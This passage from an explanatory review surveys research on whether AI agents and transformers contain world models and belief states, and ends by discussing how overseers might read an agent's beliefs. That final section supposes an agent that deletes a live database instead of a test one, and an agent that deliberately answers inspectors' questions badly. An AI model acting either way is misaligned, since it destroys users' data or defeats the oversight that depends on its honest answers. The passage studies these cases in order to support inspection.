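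All of these transformers were small, and the researchers knew the hidden states because they had written the processes. No one can calculate the ideal belief for ordinary text, so *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched Gemma-2-9B, an open language model from Google, for groups of features arranged like a simplex. It found 13 promising groups. In three of them, a point's position near the corners helped to predict the text better than any single feature did. In four, the same was true of its position in the interior. The paper calls this evidence preliminary, and the case for beliefs in large models still rests mainly on results from small ones.

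### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that one can work out how an environment behaves by querying a sufficiently capable agent, without examining the agent's internal activity.

The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, at least two actions, and fixed transition probabilities. The agent observes the state and can get from any state to any other. Given a goal, it always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. A goal can be a sequence of steps, such as reaching one state and then another, and its depth is the number of steps. The agent must achieve every goal of depth up to n with at least 1 − δ times the highest possible probability, where δ is its failure rate.

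Suppose that taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with probability 0.3, and a questioner wants to discover this number. The questioner asks the agent to try the action ten times and to commit itself beforehand: it succeeds either by starting with a left move and reaching s′ at most k times, or by starting with a right move and reaching s′ more than k times. The agent cannot influence the outcomes, so it should commit to the likelier alternative. For k = 2, the probability of at most two successes is 0.38, and the agent moves right. For k = 3, the probability of at most three is 0.65, and it moves left. The point where its choice changes shows that the transition probability is close to 0.3. Repeating this for every state and action gives a model P̂ of the whole environment, with an error of at most

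|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a transition with probability P = 0.3, a goal depth of 101 and a failure rate of 10%, the error bound is 0.07. The bound shrinks as goals get deeper, so an agent that can complete very long tasks must have an accurate model, even if it often fails at them. The bound is much less useful for rare events. If P = 0.001, it is 0.005 for the same agent, almost five times the probability. The agent's model could therefore miss a rare transition, including a dangerous one.

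The theorem does not apply to agents whose goals all concern only the next state. Such an agent only needs to know which action is more likely to reach the goal state, so it makes the same choice whether the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.5 or 0.99 and 0.01. Richens and colleagues proved that no procedure can recover even rough transition probabilities from its choices.

The method was also tested on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but its average error still fell at about the predicted rate as the agents mastered deeper goals.

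The theorem by Richens and colleagues gives a way to decode the environment's transition rule from an agent's choices. It implies nothing about how activity changes inside the agent. A vast table listing the right action for every goal would also contain a world model in this sense. They say explicitly that they prove the model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan.

### Does the theorem cover hidden states?

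The original proof does not cover partially observable tasks. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to these tasks and to agents that choose at random. Oddly, the extension holds even if all states look identical. In that case, the best an agent can do is commit to one alternative and wander at random until it has made enough attempts, without ever knowing whether it succeeded.

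This is possible because the goals refer to the true states. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred to observations instead, an agent in a world where everything looks the same could be optimal while knowing nothing about that world. The result might also fail if goals had deadlines. It therefore gives little reason to expect that an agent tracks beliefs.

In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) addresses the question more directly by asking what an agent must remember. The agent bets on future observations, and its regret is the share of the best possible success rate that it fails to achieve. If two histories call for opposite bets and the agent's memory does not distinguish them, the agent must do badly after at least one of them.

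In the reversal task, for example, two histories can both end with a failure on A but differ in what came before. If the failure followed a long run of rewards, A will be rewarded next with probability 0.64. If it followed a run of failures, the probability is 0.24. An agent that remembers only the last event has to make the same bet in both cases. Betting that A will be rewarded is the right choice after the first history, but after the second it succeeds with probability 0.24 instead of 0.76. The agent does better on average by betting against A, which is wrong only after the first history, where it succeeds with probability 0.36 instead of 0.64. Its average regret is then 22%, and an agent with lower regret on these bets must distinguish the two histories.

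This does not require the agent to have a full belief. Bets with even odds show only whether it considers an event more likely than not, and Nayebi proves that two environments with different probabilities can require the same bets. To recover the probabilities, the questioner has to offer a choice between a bet on the event and a lottery with a known chance of winning, and vary that chance. With K lotteries and an average regret of δ, the mean squared error of the recovered probabilities is at most 2δ + 1/(4K²). For ten lotteries and a regret of 1%, this is 0.0225, a typical error of up to about 0.15.

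A network trained on partially observable tasks therefore needs to model the world only as far as those tasks require. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) similarly argues that if an agent sees only its own trajectory, whatever it knows about the world has to be in its memory. To perform well, the agent must remember the distinctions that its tasks test, but it doesn't have to remember any others. This agrees with the finding that networks can predict value without full beliefs.

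### Good directions from an impossible map

A model can perform well on a narrow measure and still have an incoherent world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions from taxi rides in Manhattan. The true map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The models chose a legal next turn nearly 100% of the time, usually found the shortest route, and had activity that seemed to encode the current location.

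Vafa and colleagues use a game to show why legal next steps are little evidence of a world model. Players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 disks, a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

They proposed two stricter tests. The first checks whether a model allows the same continuations after two routes that end at the same intersection. This resembles the requirement that a network treat the histories 110 and 101 alike when they lead to the same belief. The second checks whether, after two routes that end at different intersections, the model allows the continuations that tell those places apart. The taxi models did poorly. The map that the researchers reconstructed from the models' output contained streets with impossible orientations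 and nonexistent flyovers. The models' route-finding also broke down when detours forced them off their chosen path. Models of Othello and logic puzzles had similar problems.

The state of the world can be decoded from these models, but they fail a test of state transitions, and this failure has practical consequences. In a follow-up, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and other colleagues repeatedly fitted a trained model to small new datasets and checked whether it extrapolated as the proposed world model would. Models that predicted planetary orbits well did not extrapolate according to Newton's laws.

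One weakness of the taxi tests is that their results can depend on a chosen probability threshold. A language model gives every continuation some probability, so the researchers had to set a minimum above which a continuation counts as allowed. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) avoids such a threshold by using adversarial sequences meant to expose errors. It also repeats the warning that decoders can make an unsound world model look sound. The evidence it describes from board games is mixed. Changing a decoded board position can change a model's moves, but a different analysis of an Othello model found its world model fragmented.

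The taxi results are consistent with the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which applies to agents that succeed at a wide range of goals, because the taxi model fails on detours. They also fit the results of Shai and colleagues. In a process with three hidden states, confusing any two of them leads to worse predictions within a few tokens, so training corrects the error. In a city with thousands of intersections, a model can confuse two places and still predict well, as long as most rides continue in the same way from both. How coherent a world model becomes probably depends on how often its errors affect predictions or rewards during training.

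### What the brain comparisons add

Experiments on the OFC give an independent reason to think that the system infers hidden states, which studies of artificial agents usually lack. Expert rats and mice behave as inference predicts, and silencing the region impairs that behavior. When small networks trained on similar tasks develop similar codes, it is more plausible that tracking hidden states is a common solution rather than a peculiarity of one architecture. The same tests of how long activity takes to settle, or of whether beliefs can be translated back into activity, would be equally useful for artificial agents whose beliefs researchers can calculate.

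Nayebi's theory suggests why such similarities should occur. If two agents have almost no regret on the same bets, and neither keeps any distinction that the bets do not require, their memory states must correspond one to one. Mikulik and colleagues found that many trained networks do keep unnecessary distinctions, so the condition often fails. Even when it holds, the correspondence can be any relabeling, and the theorem does not require similar geometry or neurons.

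These comparisons cannot show that a large AI system has a world model. They involve networks with tens or hundreds of units and tasks with a handful of hidden states that researchers chose in advance. A language model acting as an agent has to track things such as what a user wants and whether a program has finished, and no one has a list of all the relevant states. Even if the model resembled a brain, its world model could be inaccurate, since animals also hold false beliefs.

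### Reading an agent's beliefs

Suppose an AI agent is told to clear a test database and deletes a live one instead. A log of its commands would not show why, but a reliable readout of the agent's beliefs could help explain it. If the agent had been 98% sure the database was a test copy, it was mistaken and needed better information. If it had been only 5% sure, it knew the risk and went ahead, which is a problem with its goals or its caution. A readout could also prevent some accidents, for instance if the agent had to ask a person whenever its confidence that an action was reversible fell below 95%.

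One way to get such a readout is to question the agent. Richens and colleagues propose extracting world models from capable agents to check whether their plans are safe, and their method works even when the weights are private. However, the number of questions grows quickly with the size of the environment. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 possible transitions, so asking 50 questions about each would take 100,000 questions. Also, under the standard theorem, the method recovers the true environment, whereas an inspector often wants to know where the agent is wrong. Richens and colleagues show that the same method recovers the agent's own model if the agent acts nearly optimally according to that model. But an agent that deliberately answered badly would violate this assumption, and its answers could not be trusted.

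Reading beliefs from activity does not depend on the agent's cooperation in the same way, but the inspector has to know which hidden states to look for and needs examples in which the right belief is known. The decoder also has to keep working in unfamiliar situations. When Lambrechts and colleagues made their agents act more randomly than usual, the activity still carried information about beliefs, though less of it. Before relying on a readout, the inspector should change the decoded belief and check that the agent's behavior changes accordingly, as Bush and colleagues did with plans.

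Finally, an agent may not have the belief an inspector wants to read, because training need not preserve distinctions that never affected the training objective. If whether a database was live never mattered in training, the agent's internal activity may not differ between live databases and others. A decoder would then fail to tell them apart, even though the agent was hiding nothing.
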